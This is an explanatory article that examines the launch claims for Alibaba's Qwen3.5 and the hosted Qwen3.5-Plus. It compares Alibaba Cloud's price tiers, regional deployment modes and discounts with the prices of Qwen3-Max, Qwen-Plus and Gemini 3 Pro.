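# Qwen3.5 pricing, the hosted Qwen3.5-Plus and the claims about its inference cost

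## What Alibaba announced in February 2026

Qwen3.5 is a large language model that takes in text, images or video and writes text or code. The Chinese technology company Alibaba released it on 16 February 2026, the eve of the Lunar New Year. Anyone can download one version, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and run it on their own machines. Alibaba also sells access to a version on its own servers, Qwen3.5-Plus, which can handle a million tokens in one request (a token is often a word or part of one). Within a day, news outlets in China and abroad reported that the new model was 60% cheaper to use than its predecessor and eight times better at large workloads, and that its price was about one eighteenth that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

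Some of these claims are about price, and others may be about serving cost. The price is what a customer pays Alibaba to process a given amount of text, and the serving cost is what the operator, whether Alibaba or someone else, spends on hardware and power to process it. The two don't always change together, because a company may sell at a loss to gain market share or keep the savings when its costs fall.

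Alibaba was competing for customers when it released Qwen3.5. CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases flagship Qwen3.5 model ahead of Chinese New Year* (2026) described a rush of launches before the holiday by ByteDance, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, all trying to get ahead of the next model from DeepSeek, the Chinese startup whose R1 model had disrupted the industry a year earlier. A Reuters story carried by the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK, *Alibaba looks to beat benchmarks with Qwen push* (2026), added that ByteDance and DeepSeek dominated the Chinese chatbot market, and that Alibaba had just increased its chatbot's active users sevenfold by giving away coupons for food and drink.

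### Tokens and bills

A language model reads and writes in tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Alibaba's Qwen team enlarged that vocabulary from about 150,000 entries to 250,000 for Qwen3.5, according to Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Qwen3.5*. More words now have their own token, so the same sentence usually takes fewer tokens.

Businesses mostly reach a hosted model through an application programming interface, or API, a channel through which their software sends requests to the operator's servers and gets replies back. Alibaba Cloud, the group's computing arm, charges for each request by the token. It has one rate for input, which is everything the customer sends, and a higher rate for output, which is everything the model generates. The gap between the rates has a technical basis. The hardware can read the tokens of a prompt together, in a phase called prefill, but it has to generate the reply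 one token after another, in a phase called decoding, and this ties up the chips for longer per token. With rates in yuan per million tokens, the bill for a request is

(input tokens × input rate + output tokens × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000.

Qwen3.5 can write out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and Alibaba Cloud bills these thinking tokens as output even if the customer never reads them. Users of the Qwen Chat website can choose a "Fast" mode that uses no thinking tokens, a "Thinking" mode for hard problems, or an "Auto" mode that adapts its use of thinking. Developers using the API turn reasoning on with a setting in their code. Alibaba Cloud's product page, *qwen3.5-plus*, lists a maximum of 81,920 tokens for one chain of thought.

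If input cost 1 yuan per million tokens and output cost 6 yuan, a customer who sent a 10,000-token document with a question and got a 500-token answer would pay 0.013 yuan, made up of 0.010 for the input and 0.003 for the answer. If the model first generated 4,000 thinking tokens, they would add 0.024 yuan and bring the bill to 0.037 yuan, nearly three times as much for an answer of the same length. "Cheaper to use" could therefore mean a lower rate per token or fewer tokens per task. The figures on the product page are list prices (the published rates before promotions), which don't show how many tokens a task will take.

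### The downloadable model and the hosted one

Downloading a model means downloading its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers its developers set by training it. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion of them. It uses a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, so only 17 billion parameters are active at a time (the "A17B" in the name). The operator still has to keep all 397 billion in memory, because the next token may need different ones.

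According to the AI news site The Decoder, Alibaba published the weights under the Apache 2.0 license, which permits commercial use and modification. Any cloud company can therefore run the model and set its own price. Few individuals could run it at full size, since the files total 807 gigabytes.

Qwen3.5-Plus is the hosted counterpart of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, but Alibaba's own texts differ on how the two names relate. In its English press release, Alibaba (2026) wrote that Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was "also named" Qwen3.5-Plus. Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.5-Plus, Undercutting Gemini 3 Pro on Cost* (2026) accordingly reported that Alibaba had put Qwen3.5-Plus on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In the launch post on Alibaba Cloud, however, the Qwen team used the name only for the hosted service, which has built-in tools and a context window (the most tokens a model can handle in one request)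 of one million tokens.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, found the naming "a little confusing" and quoted Junyang Lin, a researcher on the Qwen team, who described Plus as a hosted API version of the 397-billion-parameter model. The downloadable model natively supports about 256,000 tokens, while the hosted one supports a million and adds web search and a tool for running code. In the model card published with the weights, Qwen also calls Plus the hosted version "corresponding to" the downloadable model.

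So Qwen3.5-Plus is probably the same network that anyone can download, with extras. This helps outsiders test the claims, because they can measure the downloadable model on their own hardware. But it also makes the launch reports easy to misread. Alibaba published its speed figures for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, while the price of 0.8 yuan is for Qwen3.5-Plus on Alibaba Cloud, so a report that attributes both to "Qwen3.5" mixes figures for the model and the hosted service.

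### Three candidates for the predecessor

A claim that something is 60% cheaper means little without a baseline, and at least three earlier Alibaba models could reasonably count as the predecessor.

Qwen3-Max was the largest, with more than a trillion parameters. Alibaba never released its weights, so customers could only use it as a service. VentureBeat called it Alibaba's previous flagship. It was also the most recent in a sense, since CnTechPost noted that Alibaba had launched a reasoning version, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, only the month before. The South China Morning Post, as cited in Benzinga's *Alibaba Challenges US Dominance With Qwen 3.5 Launch* (2026), named that version as Qwen3.5's predecessor.

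Qwen3-235B-A22B is a downloadable mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active per token. It belongs to the Qwen3 series, which Alibaba introduced in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company promoted the series partly on lower deployment costs. In September 2025, The Star's *Alibaba releases record-setting next-generation Qwen3 model to cut costs by 90%* (2025) still described Qwen3-235B-A22B as the company's flagship. It is the closest relative of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B because it is also an open model and has a similar design.

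Qwen-Plus was Alibaba Cloud's earlier mid-priced hosted model, a position Qwen3.5-Plus now holds. A business already paying for Qwen-Plus would naturally take "cheaper than its predecessor" to mean that its own bill would be lower.

Reporters did not agree on which model was Qwen3.5's predecessor. In one sentence, The Decoder called Qwen3-Max the "much larger predecessor" and Qwen3-235B the "direct predecessor". The Qwen team also used several baselines in its launch post on Alibaba Cloud. The older Qwen model is Qwen3-Max-Thinking in the table of language tests, the vision model Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B in the table of image and video tests, and Qwen3-235B-A22B in the table for base models (models before the final stages of training).

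Qwen3-Max is the most relevant comparison for efficiency, because Alibaba's central argument was that a much smaller model now did the same work. Any comparison of cost therefore depends partly on whether the two models perform equally well. CnTechPost reported that Qwen3.5 outperformed Qwen3-Max, while Alibaba wrote of "matching" it and the Qwen team called the performance "comparable". The team's own scores support the weaker claim, except on agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions with software tools. On Terminal Bench 2, a test of work at a computer's command line, Qwen3.5 scored 52.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking 22.5. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scores were 76.4 and 75.3. The older model scored higher on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, by 85.9 to 83.6, and on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, by 93.3 to 91.3.

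### The claims side by side

The 60% and the eightfold gain reached English readers mostly through the Reuters story. Other outlets printed close variants, among them Verdict, eWeek's *Alibaba Launches Qwen3.5 AI Model With 60% Lower Costs, 8x Throughput* (2026) and National Technology News' *Alibaba launches Qwen3.5 AI model claiming performance gains over Western rivals*. Reports that followed the Chinese launch material, such as CnTechPost's and Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba releases Qianwen 3.5, performance comparable to Gemini 3* (2026), had a different set of numbers. (Qianwen is the Chinese name of Qwen.)

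| Account | The 60% | The gain in speed or capacity | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, on RTHK | "60 percent cheaper to use" | "eight times better at processing large workloads" | "its immediate predecessor" |
| Verdict | "reduces usage costs by 60%" | "up to eight times the workload" | "its predecessor" |
| eWeek | "60% cheaper to run" | "eight times the throughput" on large workloads | "its predecessor" |
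| National Technology News | operates "60 per cent more cheaply" | "eight times better throughput" on large workloads | "its predecessor" |
| CnTechPost | 60% less memory in deployment | up to 19 times the throughput; 8.6 and 19.0 times in decoding | Qwen3-Max for the decoding figures |
| Wallstreetcn | 60% less memory in deployment | up to 19 times the throughput | Qwen3-Max, by context |
| Launch post on Alibaba Cloud | no such figure for price, cost or memory | 8.6 and 19.0 times in decoding; 3.5 and 7.2 times in decoding | Qwen3-Max; Qwen3-235B-A22B |
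| Press release by Alibaba | "a significant reduction in deployment expenses" | no figure | Qwen3-Max |

The four English news reports at the top should count as one piece of evidence. RTHK, Verdict and National Technology News all quote the same sentence from a company statement, about "a new benchmark for capability per unit of inference cost" (inference means running a finished model). eWeek omits the sentence but gives the same pair of numbers. All four reports paraphrase the numbers instead of quoting Alibaba, and the paraphrases differ in substance. "Cheaper to use" means the model has a lower price, while "cheaper to run" means it has a lower serving cost, which may or may not benefit customers.

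In the Chinese launch material, the 60% figure refers to memory use. An operator serving a model needs enough memory on its graphics processors (GPUs) to hold the model's weights and handle the requests in progress. A model that needs 60% less memory fits on fewer GPUs, so each running copy costs less. The effect on cost per token depends on how many tokens those GPUs process, and Alibaba still decides what price to charge. CnTechPost and Wallstreetcn both mention Qwen3-Max in the sentence about the memory saving or the one just before it, but neither explicitly calls it the baseline. BestHub's *Alibaba’s Qwen 3.5‑Plus*, a summary of a Chinese article, does identify Qwen3-Max as the baseline, but the summary is careless and gives the number of active parameters as 170 billion, ten times the correct figure. The parameter counts also suggest that Qwen3-Max is the baseline, since Qwen3.5's 397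 billion is about 60% less than Qwen3-Max's trillion.

The Qwen team gave another 60% figure in the launch post, writing that the larger vocabulary improves the efficiency of encoding and decoding text by 10–60% across most languages. This would lower a customer's bill, because text that takes fewer tokens costs less at the same price per token. If each token carries 60% more text, the top of the range, the same text takes 37.5% fewer tokens, so it would cost 37.5% less rather than 60% less.

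The launch post is an obvious source for the "eight times". In it, the Qwen team reported that the decoding throughput of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is 8.6 times that of Qwen3-Max at a context length of 32K tokens and 19.0 times at 256K. Decoding throughput is the number of output tokens that given hardware generates per second for all users together. Dropping the decimal from 8.6 gives eight, though rounding would give nine. The team also reported gains over Qwen3-235B-A22B of 3.5 times at 32K and 7.2 times at 256K, but neither figure yields eight as easily. If Reuters' number does come from the 8.6, the "immediate predecessor" was Qwen3-Max.

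The phrase "large workloads" fits this less well. It might mean long documents or many simultaneous requests. If Alibaba meant long documents, it would naturally have cited the figure for 256K tokens, which is more than twice as large. Chinese reports gave that figure as "up to 19 times". Verdict's wording, that the model "handles up to eight times the workload", is even further from a ratio of tokens per second, and a reader could take it to mean that the model accepts inputs eight times as long.

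The two English numbers are also hard to read as measurements of the same thing. If a given set of chips generates eight times as many tokens per second, each output token takes an eighth of the chip time, a saving of 87.5%. If the model is only 60% cheaper to run, it must have other large costs that fell by less, or reach the eightfold gain on only some of its work. Either is quite possible, but the numbers are easier to reconcile if the 60% referred to the price, or loosely to the memory figure, rather than to the running cost.

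The memory figure seems the more likely source of the "60% cheaper" claim. It was circulating on launch day, it is exactly 60%, and its baseline appears to be Qwen3-Max, which would also explain the "eight times". Alibaba's English release also placed the "reduction in deployment expenses" next to Qwen3-Max, which could easily have become "60% cheaper" in later reports. However, Reuters wrote "cheaper to use", which is an odd way to describe memory, and Alibaba may really have cut its price by 60% relative to one of its older hosted models. Price lists can test that. The Chinese reports compared the price of Qwen3.5-Plus with that of Gemini 3 Pro but not with that of an older Qwen, which suggests, though weakly, that the 60% was not a price cut.

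Caixin attributed the comparison with Gemini to Alibaba, including both the price of 0.8 yuan ($0.12) per million tokens and the claim that this was about one eighteenth of Gemini 3 Pro's price. Although Caixin's headline used the word "cost", the comparison is between prices and doesn't show what either company spends to serve its model. Wallstreetcn's wording, "as low as 0.8 yuan", is more exact, because 0.8 yuan is the lowest input rate on Alibaba Cloud's product page and output costs more. The rate also applies only in certain locations. The Decoder reported an input price of $0.40, more than three times Caixin's dollar figure.

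It is unclear from the public record what the 60% measured or against which model. The full text of the statement that Reuters drew on would probably settle this, but only the fragments in news stories appear to be public. The sentence those stories quote is missing from Alibaba's English press release and from the Qwen team's post, so Reuters must have had a different document, and its reporters may also have had a briefing. Verdict reported that Qwen3.5 supports 201 languages, up from 82 "in the previous iteration", whereas Alibaba and the Qwen team both gave 119 for the Qwen3 series. Verdict may have made a mistake, or the statement may have compared Qwen3.5 with something other than the Qwen3 series.

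## The price list of the hosted Qwen3.5-Plus and its predecessors

Alibaba Cloud publishes a price list for the models it hosts and has revised it several times since late 2025. Comparing the current list with older versions shows what Qwen3.5-Plus costs, how its price has changed, and whether it was ever 60% cheaper than an earlier Qwen model.

### The hosted product

Qwen3.5-Plus has a context window of one million tokens, but Alibaba Cloud limits the input to 991,808 tokens, or 983,616 in thinking mode, and the answer to 65,536 tokens.

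Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* (2026), as it stood on launch day, shows thinking as on by default, although the launch post treated it as something developers switch on. Developers therefore pay for thinking tokens unless they turn it off. Web search, one of the built-in tools, works through the access points in Beijing, Singapore and Virginia but not Frankfurt.

Alibaba Cloud sells the model under a general name, qwen3.5-plus, and as dated snapshots that do not change. The general name still refers to the snapshot of 15 February 2026. On 20 April the company added another, which it describes as significantly faster and substantially better at programming as an agent. It charges the same for both. Customers have to request the April snapshot by name, and in Beijing they can send it only one million tokens a minute, against five million for the general name. The April snapshot may cost Alibaba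 less to serve if it needs less chip time per token, but the company could also have made it faster by giving each customer more hardware.

The price lists don't show how Qwen3.5-Plus relates to the downloadable model, because Alibaba Cloud does not disclose the parameter counts of its commercial models. It also doesn't connect the April snapshot to any downloadable weights, so outside tests of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B are a better guide to the February version than to the April one.

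### Rates by length and location

The rate depends on the length of the input and where Alibaba Cloud handles the request. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*, the number of input tokens determines a request's price tier, and the company charges all input and output tokens at that tier's rates. "128K" means exactly 128,000 tokens. The table gives list prices per million tokens in early December 2026, input first and output second, with Alibaba's currency conversions in brackets.

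| Input tokens per request | Beijing, and "Global" in Virginia and Frankfurt | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 128K | 0.8 / 4.8 yuan ($0.115 / $0.688) | $0.40 / $2.40 (2.936 / 17.614 yuan) |
| 128K to 256K | 2 / 12 yuan ($0.287 / $1.72) | $0.40 / $2.40 (2.936 / 17.614 yuan) |
| 256K to 1M | 4 / 24 yuan ($0.573 / $3.44) | $0.50 / $3.00 (3.67 / 22.018 yuan) |

Output costs six times as much as input at every rate in the table. The launch reports gave such different prices because Caixin quoted the lowest rate in Beijing and The Decoder the lowest in Singapore. For short inputs, Singapore is about three and a half times as expensive as Beijing. The exact ratio depends on whether the prices are compared in yuan or dollars, because Alibaba converts its Beijing prices at about 7 yuan to the dollar and its Singapore prices at 7.34.

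Alibaba Cloud calls these options deployment modes, and the version of its list dated 1 April 2026 defines each one by where the company stores the customer's data and where it runs the model. The Beijing mode keeps both in mainland China. The Singapore mode, which the company calls "International", stores data in Singapore and may run the model anywhere except mainland China. The "Global" mode stores data in Virginia or Frankfurt and may run the model anywhere, including mainland China. An American customer who accepts the Global terms pays less than a third of the Singapore rate for short inputs. Alibaba Cloud doesn't offer Qwen3.5-Plus in the modes that keep all computing inside the United States or the European Union.

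Alibaba does sell the older Qwen-Plus with computing restricted to the United States, and the prices suggest that customers pay extra for the restriction. Qwen-Plus costs 0.8 yuan per million input tokens through the same access point in Virginia if Alibaba may run it anywhere, and 2.936 yuan if the computing has to stay in the United States. Alibaba does not explain the difference, but American data centres may be more expensive to run, or customers with legal reasons to keep data in the country may be willing to pay more.

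The Beijing rates for Qwen3.5-Plus are the same as on launch day, but Alibaba Cloud has cut others. "Global" at first had the same rates as Singapore, where the rates above 256K were $1.20 for input and $7.20 for output. By 1 April, Alibaba Cloud had moved "Global" to Beijing's rates, a cut of 71% for inputs up to 128K, and had cut Singapore's rates above 256K by 58%. Both cuts applied to the February snapshot, so they did not come from a new model. The rate for short inputs fell in "Global" but stayed at $0.40 in Singapore. Better serving software would not explain that difference, although it might have lowered Alibaba's costs in those six weeks. Alibaba may have moved the "Global" work to cheaper data centres, or decided to charge less.

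### What a long request costs

The advertised 0.8 yuan applies only to the first eighth or so of the million-token window. Suppose a customer sends a text of 300,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel, and gets 5,000 tokens of output. In Beijing the request falls into the top tier, and the bill is

(300,000 × 4 + 5,000 × 24) ÷ 1,000,000 = 1.32 yuan.

At the lowest tier's rates of 0.8 and 4.8 yuan, the request would have cost 0.264 yuan, so the customer pays five times what the advertised rate implies. The same request in Singapore costs $0.165, or 1.21 yuan at Alibaba's conversion rate. Beijing is much cheaper for short inputs, but above 256K it is 9% more expensive than Singapore, or 15% if both bills are in dollars. At launch, however, the request would have cost $0.396 in Singapore, about twice the Beijing price.

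Because the tier applies to the whole request, the charge jumps at each boundary. In Beijing, 256,000 input tokens cost 0.512 yuan, and one more token raises the charge to 1.024 yuan. Customers can avoid the jump by splitting a text across several requests. Three requests of 100,000 tokens each, with 5,000 tokens of output in total, cost 0.264 yuan, about 1.06 yuan less than sending the same text in one request. But splitting the text prevents the model from processing all of it at once, which matters if the question is about how chapter 2 relates to chapter 40.

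The maximum input with thinking on, 983,616 tokens, costs 3.93 yuan in Beijing or $0.49 in Singapore, excluding output. At the top tier's output rate, a chain of thought of the maximum length, 81,920 tokens, would add 1.97 yuan to the 300,000-token request in Beijing, more than the charge for the input. The limit of five million tokens a minute allows about 16 requests of 300,000 tokens, or five that nearly fill the context window.

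Long inputs cost more to serve because of the model's design. But the price tiers can't closely track that cost, because the rate per token for the same model rises fivefold from the shortest to the longest inputs in Beijing and by only a quarter in Singapore.

### Batch and cache discounts

In Beijing, customers pay half price if they upload a file of requests and let the company process it when its machines are less busy. The 300,000-token request then costs 0.66 yuan. The discount does not apply in Singapore, in the "Global" mode, or to "Batch Chat", an alternative for which the company charges the full rate in Beijing. On launch day, the company listed half-price batches for Qwen-Plus but not for Qwen3.5-Plus, which had them by April. According to Alibaba Cloud, customers can't combine the batch discount with savings plans, free quotas or the discount for cached input.

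Caching helps customers who send the same text repeatedly, for example to ask several questions about one contract. The operator can store the results of reading the shared opening part and skip that work next time. Alibaba Cloud's *Context Cache* describes two versions, both with a minimum of 1,024 tokens:

- With the explicit cache, the customer marks what to store and pays 125% of the input rate the first time. Each later use costs 10% of the input rate. The stored text expires after five minutes, but each use restarts the clock.
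- The implicit cache works automatically. Customers pay the normal rate the first time and 20% for any part that the system recognises later, but Alibaba Cloud doesn't guarantee that it will recognise anything.

The explicit cache saves money from the second request, since reading a text twice costs 135% of the normal price of one reading with the cache and 200% without it. Ten questions about the 300,000-token novel, each with 5,000 tokens of output, would cost 13.20 yuan in Beijing at the normal rates. With an explicit cache, the first reading costs 1.50 yuan, the nine others 0.12 yuan each and the output 1.20 yuan, for a total of 3.78 yuan, or 71% less. This ignores the few tokens in the questions and assumes that no more than five minutes pass between questions. Cached tokens apparently still count towards the tier, because Alibaba Cloud lists a higher price for reading them when the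 input is long.

These discounts can affect a customer's bill more than the choice between two models. But they have little effect on the comparison with Qwen3-Max in Beijing, because Alibaba Cloud offered batch and cache discounts on that model too.

### The 60% claim against Qwen3-Max

If "60% cheaper" referred to a price, some older Qwen model must have cost about two and a half times as much as Qwen3.5-Plus. The three candidates are Qwen3-Max and Qwen-Plus, which Alibaba Cloud sold at list prices, and Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model that any host can price as it likes.

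Alibaba Cloud updated its price list on 11 February 2026, five days before the launch, so the list shows what customers were then paying for Qwen3-Max. Alibaba Cloud's *AI PaaS billing rules* also gives these prices in yuan. The table compares them with the launch prices of Qwen3.5-Plus, per million tokens, with input before output. Qwen3-Max had an additional tier boundary at 32K and accepted inputs of up to about 258,000 tokens.

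| Place and input length | Qwen3-Max | Qwen3.5-Plus | Change in input price | Change in output price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, up to 32K | $1.20 / $6 | $0.40 / $2.40 | −67% | −60% |
| Singapore, 32K to 128K | $2.40 / $12 | $0.40 / $2.40 | −83% | −80% |
| Singapore, 128K to 252K | $3 / $15 | $0.40 / $2.40 | −87% | −84% |
| Beijing, up to 32K | 2.5 / 10 yuan | 0.8 / 4.8 yuan | −68% | −52% |
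| Beijing, 32K to 128K | 4 / 16 yuan | 0.8 / 4.8 yuan | −80% | −70% |
| Beijing, 128K to 252K | 7 / 28 yuan | 2 / 12 yuan | −71% | −57% |

The claim is true in Singapore. The output price in the lowest tier fell by exactly 60% and every other rate fell by more, so any request that both models could handle, with the same number of tokens, cost at least 60% less on Qwen3.5-Plus.

In Beijing, the saving on short requests is exactly 60% when a request has four input tokens for every output token, and less when the proportion of output is higher. A request with a 10,000-token document, 4,000 thinking tokens and a 500-token answer costs 0.0296 yuan instead of 0.070 yuan, a saving of 58%. "60% cheaper" would be a fair approximation for many customers there.

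These prices make it much more plausible that the 60% refers to an actual price difference than the launch coverage alone did, which pointed to the memory saving. The price difference matches the figure exactly in the tier that Alibaba Cloud advertises to customers outside China, and in its launch-day list the company described Qwen3.5-Plus as equal to Qwen3-Max on text at a lower cost. But with many rates to compare, a match somewhere among them is not very surprising. The lists don't show which figure the company's spokespeople had in mind.

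### A moving baseline

The comparison also depends on the date. In October 2025, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LLMs* (2025) listed Qwen3-Max at $0.861 for input and $3.441 for output in the lowest Beijing tier. Alibaba then cut the model's prices by up to half amid speculation about a new price war in China, according to Reportify's *Alibaba slashes Qwen3-Max model charges up to 50%*. By 11 February the rates were $0.359 and $1.434, 58% below the October level. Against the October prices, Qwen3.5-Plus would have been 87% cheaper for input and 80% cheaper for output. Alibaba did not change Qwen3-Max's Singapore prices during those months, which is one reason the new model compares better there.

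Qwen3-Max is also an unusually clear example of a price that has little to do with serving cost. According to Alibaba Cloud's documentation, the general name qwen3-max referred to the snapshot of 23 September 2025 in the "Global" mode in April 2026. If the documentation was right, customers could buy the same model in the same mode for $0.359 per million input tokens under the general name, or for $0.861, 2.4 times as much, under its dated name.

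### The 60% claim against Qwen-Plus

Qwen3.5-Plus's pricing was less attractive to businesses already using Qwen-Plus. Alibaba Cloud charged two output rates for Qwen-Plus, a low one for answers without thinking and a much higher one for answers with thinking, whereas Qwen3.5-Plus has a single rate for both. The prices below are per million tokens. Those for Qwen-Plus are listed in the order input, output without thinking, and output with thinking.

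| Place and input length | Qwen-Plus | Qwen3.5-Plus | Input | Output, no thinking | Output, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, up to 256K | $0.40 / $1.20 / $4 | $0.40 / $2.40 | 0% | +100% | −40% |
| Singapore, 256K to 1M, at launch | $1.20 / $3.60 / $12 | $1.20 / $7.20 | 0% | +100% | −40% |
| Singapore, 256K to 1M, by April 2026 | $1.20 / $3.60 / $12 | $0.50 / $3 | −58% | −17% | −75% |
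| Beijing, up to 128K | 0.8 / 2 / 8 yuan | 0.8 / 4.8 yuan | 0% | +140% | −40% |
| Beijing, 128K to 256K | 2.4 / 20 / 24 yuan | 2 / 12 yuan | −17% | −40% | −50% |
| Beijing, 256K to 1M | 4.8 / 48 / 64 yuan | 4 / 24 yuan | −17% | −50% | −62.5% |

For short inputs, the new model is cheaper only for customers who use thinking. In Beijing, processing the 10,000-token document and generating a 500-token answer without thinking costs 0.009 yuan with Qwen-Plus and 0.0104 yuan with Qwen3.5-Plus, which is 16% more. If both models first generate 4,000 thinking tokens, Qwen-Plus costs 0.044 yuan and Qwen3.5-Plus 0.0296 yuan, which is 33% less.

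The default setting could make an upgrade more expensive than these figures suggest. Alibaba Cloud marks Qwen3.5-Plus as thinking by default but has no such note for Qwen-Plus. If a customer had been running Qwen-Plus without thinking and changed only the model's name, the price of the same question could therefore more than triple, from 0.009 yuan to 0.0296 yuan, though the answer might be better.

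At launch, no request could be 60% cheaper on Qwen3.5-Plus than on Qwen-Plus, assuming equal numbers of tokens. Only the rate for thinking output in Beijing's longest tier fell by more than 60%. The input rate in that tier fell by 17%, so a request would need about 1.3 output tokens for every input token to save 60% overall. Requests in that tier have at least 256,000 input tokens, so they would need more than 330,000 output tokens, over twice what the model can generate. The larger vocabulary would reduce the number of tokens for some texts, but it is unlikely to bring the saving to 60% for most customers in English or Chinese. So if the 60% was a price comparison between Alibaba's own hosted models, the baseline was Qwen3-Max.

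This changed for long inputs when Alibaba cut a price in Singapore some weeks after the claim appeared in the press. After the cut, a request with 300,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, including thinking, costs $0.42 on Qwen-Plus and $0.165 on Qwen3.5-Plus, or 61% less.

### Later models

Qwen3-Max had disappeared from Alibaba Cloud's price list by late November 2026, probably because the company had retired it. Under its *Model decommissioning policy*, Alibaba Cloud gives customers at least three months' notice before it shuts down a stable model, and removes the model's documentation after the shutdown. One group of models went out of service on 10 October 2026, but the policy does not name them. Qwen-Plus is still sold at the same Beijing rates as in October 2025.

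Newer models in the same middle tier cost more than Qwen3.5-Plus. Alibaba Cloud charges 2 yuan per million input tokens and 12 yuan per million output tokens for Qwen3.6-Plus, whose first snapshot dates from 2 April 2026, less than seven weeks after the launch of Qwen3.5. These rates are two and a half times those of Qwen3.5-Plus for short inputs. For inputs above 256K tokens, the rates rise to 8 and 48 yuan, so the 300,000-token request costs 2.64 yuan. The same request costs 1.92 yuan on Qwen3.7-Plus, which dates from May, before a temporary 20% discount.

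Customers can now get long inputs at the advertised 0.8 yuan from Qwen3.8-Flash, a model in Alibaba's cheapest class. It charges that rate for input and 2.7 yuan for output at every length up to a million tokens, so the 300,000-token request would cost 0.25 yuan. The price list doesn't show whether the results would be as good.

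## The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, three months before Qwen3.5. Google's *Start building with Gemini 3* lists a price of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. Longer prompts cost $4 and $18. As at Alibaba Cloud, prompt length determines the rate for the whole request, and thinking tokens count as output.

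### Where the one eighteenth comes from

Alibaba compared 0.8 yuan with $2, so the ratio depends on the exchange rate. If a dollar buys *r* yuan, Gemini 3 Pro's input costs

2*r* ÷ 0.8 = 2.5*r*

times as much as Qwen3.5-Plus's. A rate of 7.2 yuan gives exactly 18. But the dollar was worth only 6.908 yuan on 13 February 2026, the last trading day before the launch, according to FRED's *Chinese Yuan Renminbi to U.S. Dollar Spot Exchange Rate (DEXCHUS)* (2026), a series in an American central-bank database. At that rate Gemini 3 Pro cost 17.3 times as much, and Qwen3.5-Plus cost 5.8% of Gemini's price instead of the 5.6% that one eighteenth implies.

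The yuan was strengthening at the time. Caixin's *Yuan Hits Near Three-Year High* (2026) reported that it closed at 6.8672 to the dollar nine days after the launch, its strongest level in nearly three years. Alibaba may have used an older rate or its own fixed rate. Any rate from 7.0 to 7.4 gives a price ratio that rounds to 18, including the 7.34 that Alibaba Cloud uses to convert its Singapore prices for this model. The choice of rate made the gap look only about 4% larger than it was.

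The ratio is the same for output, because both companies charged six times as much for output as for input on short prompts. Whatever the mix of input and output, a customer who paid $100 for short requests to Gemini 3 Pro would have paid about $5.80 for the same numbers of tokens at Alibaba's Beijing prices. Alibaba's claim was therefore accurate for short requests.

### The ratio for other requests

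The table gives the input price and then the output price of Qwen3.5-Plus as percentages of Gemini 3 Pro's. It converts the Beijing prices at 6.908 yuan to the dollar.

| Input tokens per request | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5-Plus in Beijing | Qwen3.5-Plus in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 128K | $2 / $12 | 5.8% / 5.8% | 20% / 20% |
| 128K to 200K | $2 / $12 | 14.5% / 14.5% | 20% / 20% |
| 200K to 256K | $4 / $18 | 7.2% / 9.7% | 10% / 13.3% |
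| 256K to 1M, at launch | $4 / $18 | 14.5% / 19.3% | 30% / 40% |
| 256K to 1M, by April 2026 | $4 / $18 | 14.5% / 19.3% | 12.5% / 16.7% |

Qwen3.5-Plus was much cheaper than Gemini 3 Pro in every case, but its price was close to one eighteenth of Google's only for the shortest requests in Beijing. In Singapore, a short request cost one fifth of Google's price.

The percentages move up and down with length because the two companies raise their prices at different points. Alibaba's Beijing rates rise by a factor of 2.5 at 128K, while Google's stay the same until 200K. Between 200K and 256K, Google's input rate has doubled but Alibaba's top tier doesn't apply yet, so Qwen3.5-Plus is again cheaper relative to Gemini 3 Pro. From 200K upwards, the percentages are higher for output than for input because Google raises its output rate by only half.

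Sending the 300,000-token novel to Gemini 3 Pro and getting 5,000 tokens back costs $1.29. The same request to Qwen3.5-Plus costs about one seventh as much in Beijing. In Singapore, it cost nearly a third as much as Gemini at launch and now costs about an eighth as much. These comparisons are based on equal token counts for both models, which are unlikely because the models tokenize text differently and generate different amounts of reasoning.

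Discounts can change the ratio too. Google halves the price of Gemini's Pro models for requests that don't need an immediate response. Alibaba Cloud gives that discount on Qwen3.5-Plus only in Beijing, so for such requests a customer in Singapore pays $0.40 per million input tokens, which is 40% of Google's discounted price of $1.

### A Chinese price against a worldwide one

Alibaba seems to have written this comparison for a Chinese audience. Caixin and Wallstreetcn reported it on launch day, but Alibaba left prices and Gemini out of its English press release. A Chinese company would naturally quote Chinese customers its domestic price in yuan. Google charged the same dollar rates for Gemini 3 Pro everywhere, so it had no separate Chinese price to compare. The comparison was also the most flattering one available, because it used the lowest rate on Alibaba's list, the Beijing rate for short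 inputs.

Wallstreetcn's headline put the token price at one eighteenth of Gemini's without qualification, and a reader in London or New York could easily have assumed they would pay that price.

On launch day, customers in America and Europe could get that price only by sending their requests to Beijing. By 1 April, Alibaba had cut its "Global" rates, so they could also get it through Virginia or Frankfurt, but not if their contracts or regulators ruled out processing in mainland China.

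Google has since begun to charge for location too. On 1 July 2026, it added a 10% surcharge on many newer Gemini models for customers who want a particular region, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. This is much smaller than the price difference between Singapore and "Global" for Qwen3.5-Plus, which is about 250% on short inputs.

### Whether the two models perform equally well

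At one eighteenth of the price of Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3.5-Plus is a bargain only if it can do the same work. Alibaba said it matched Gemini 3 Pro, according to Caixin. The Qwen team's launch post on Alibaba Cloud lists scores for both models on 79 tests, 40 of language and 39 of images or video. The team tested Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is probably the same network as Qwen3.5-Plus.

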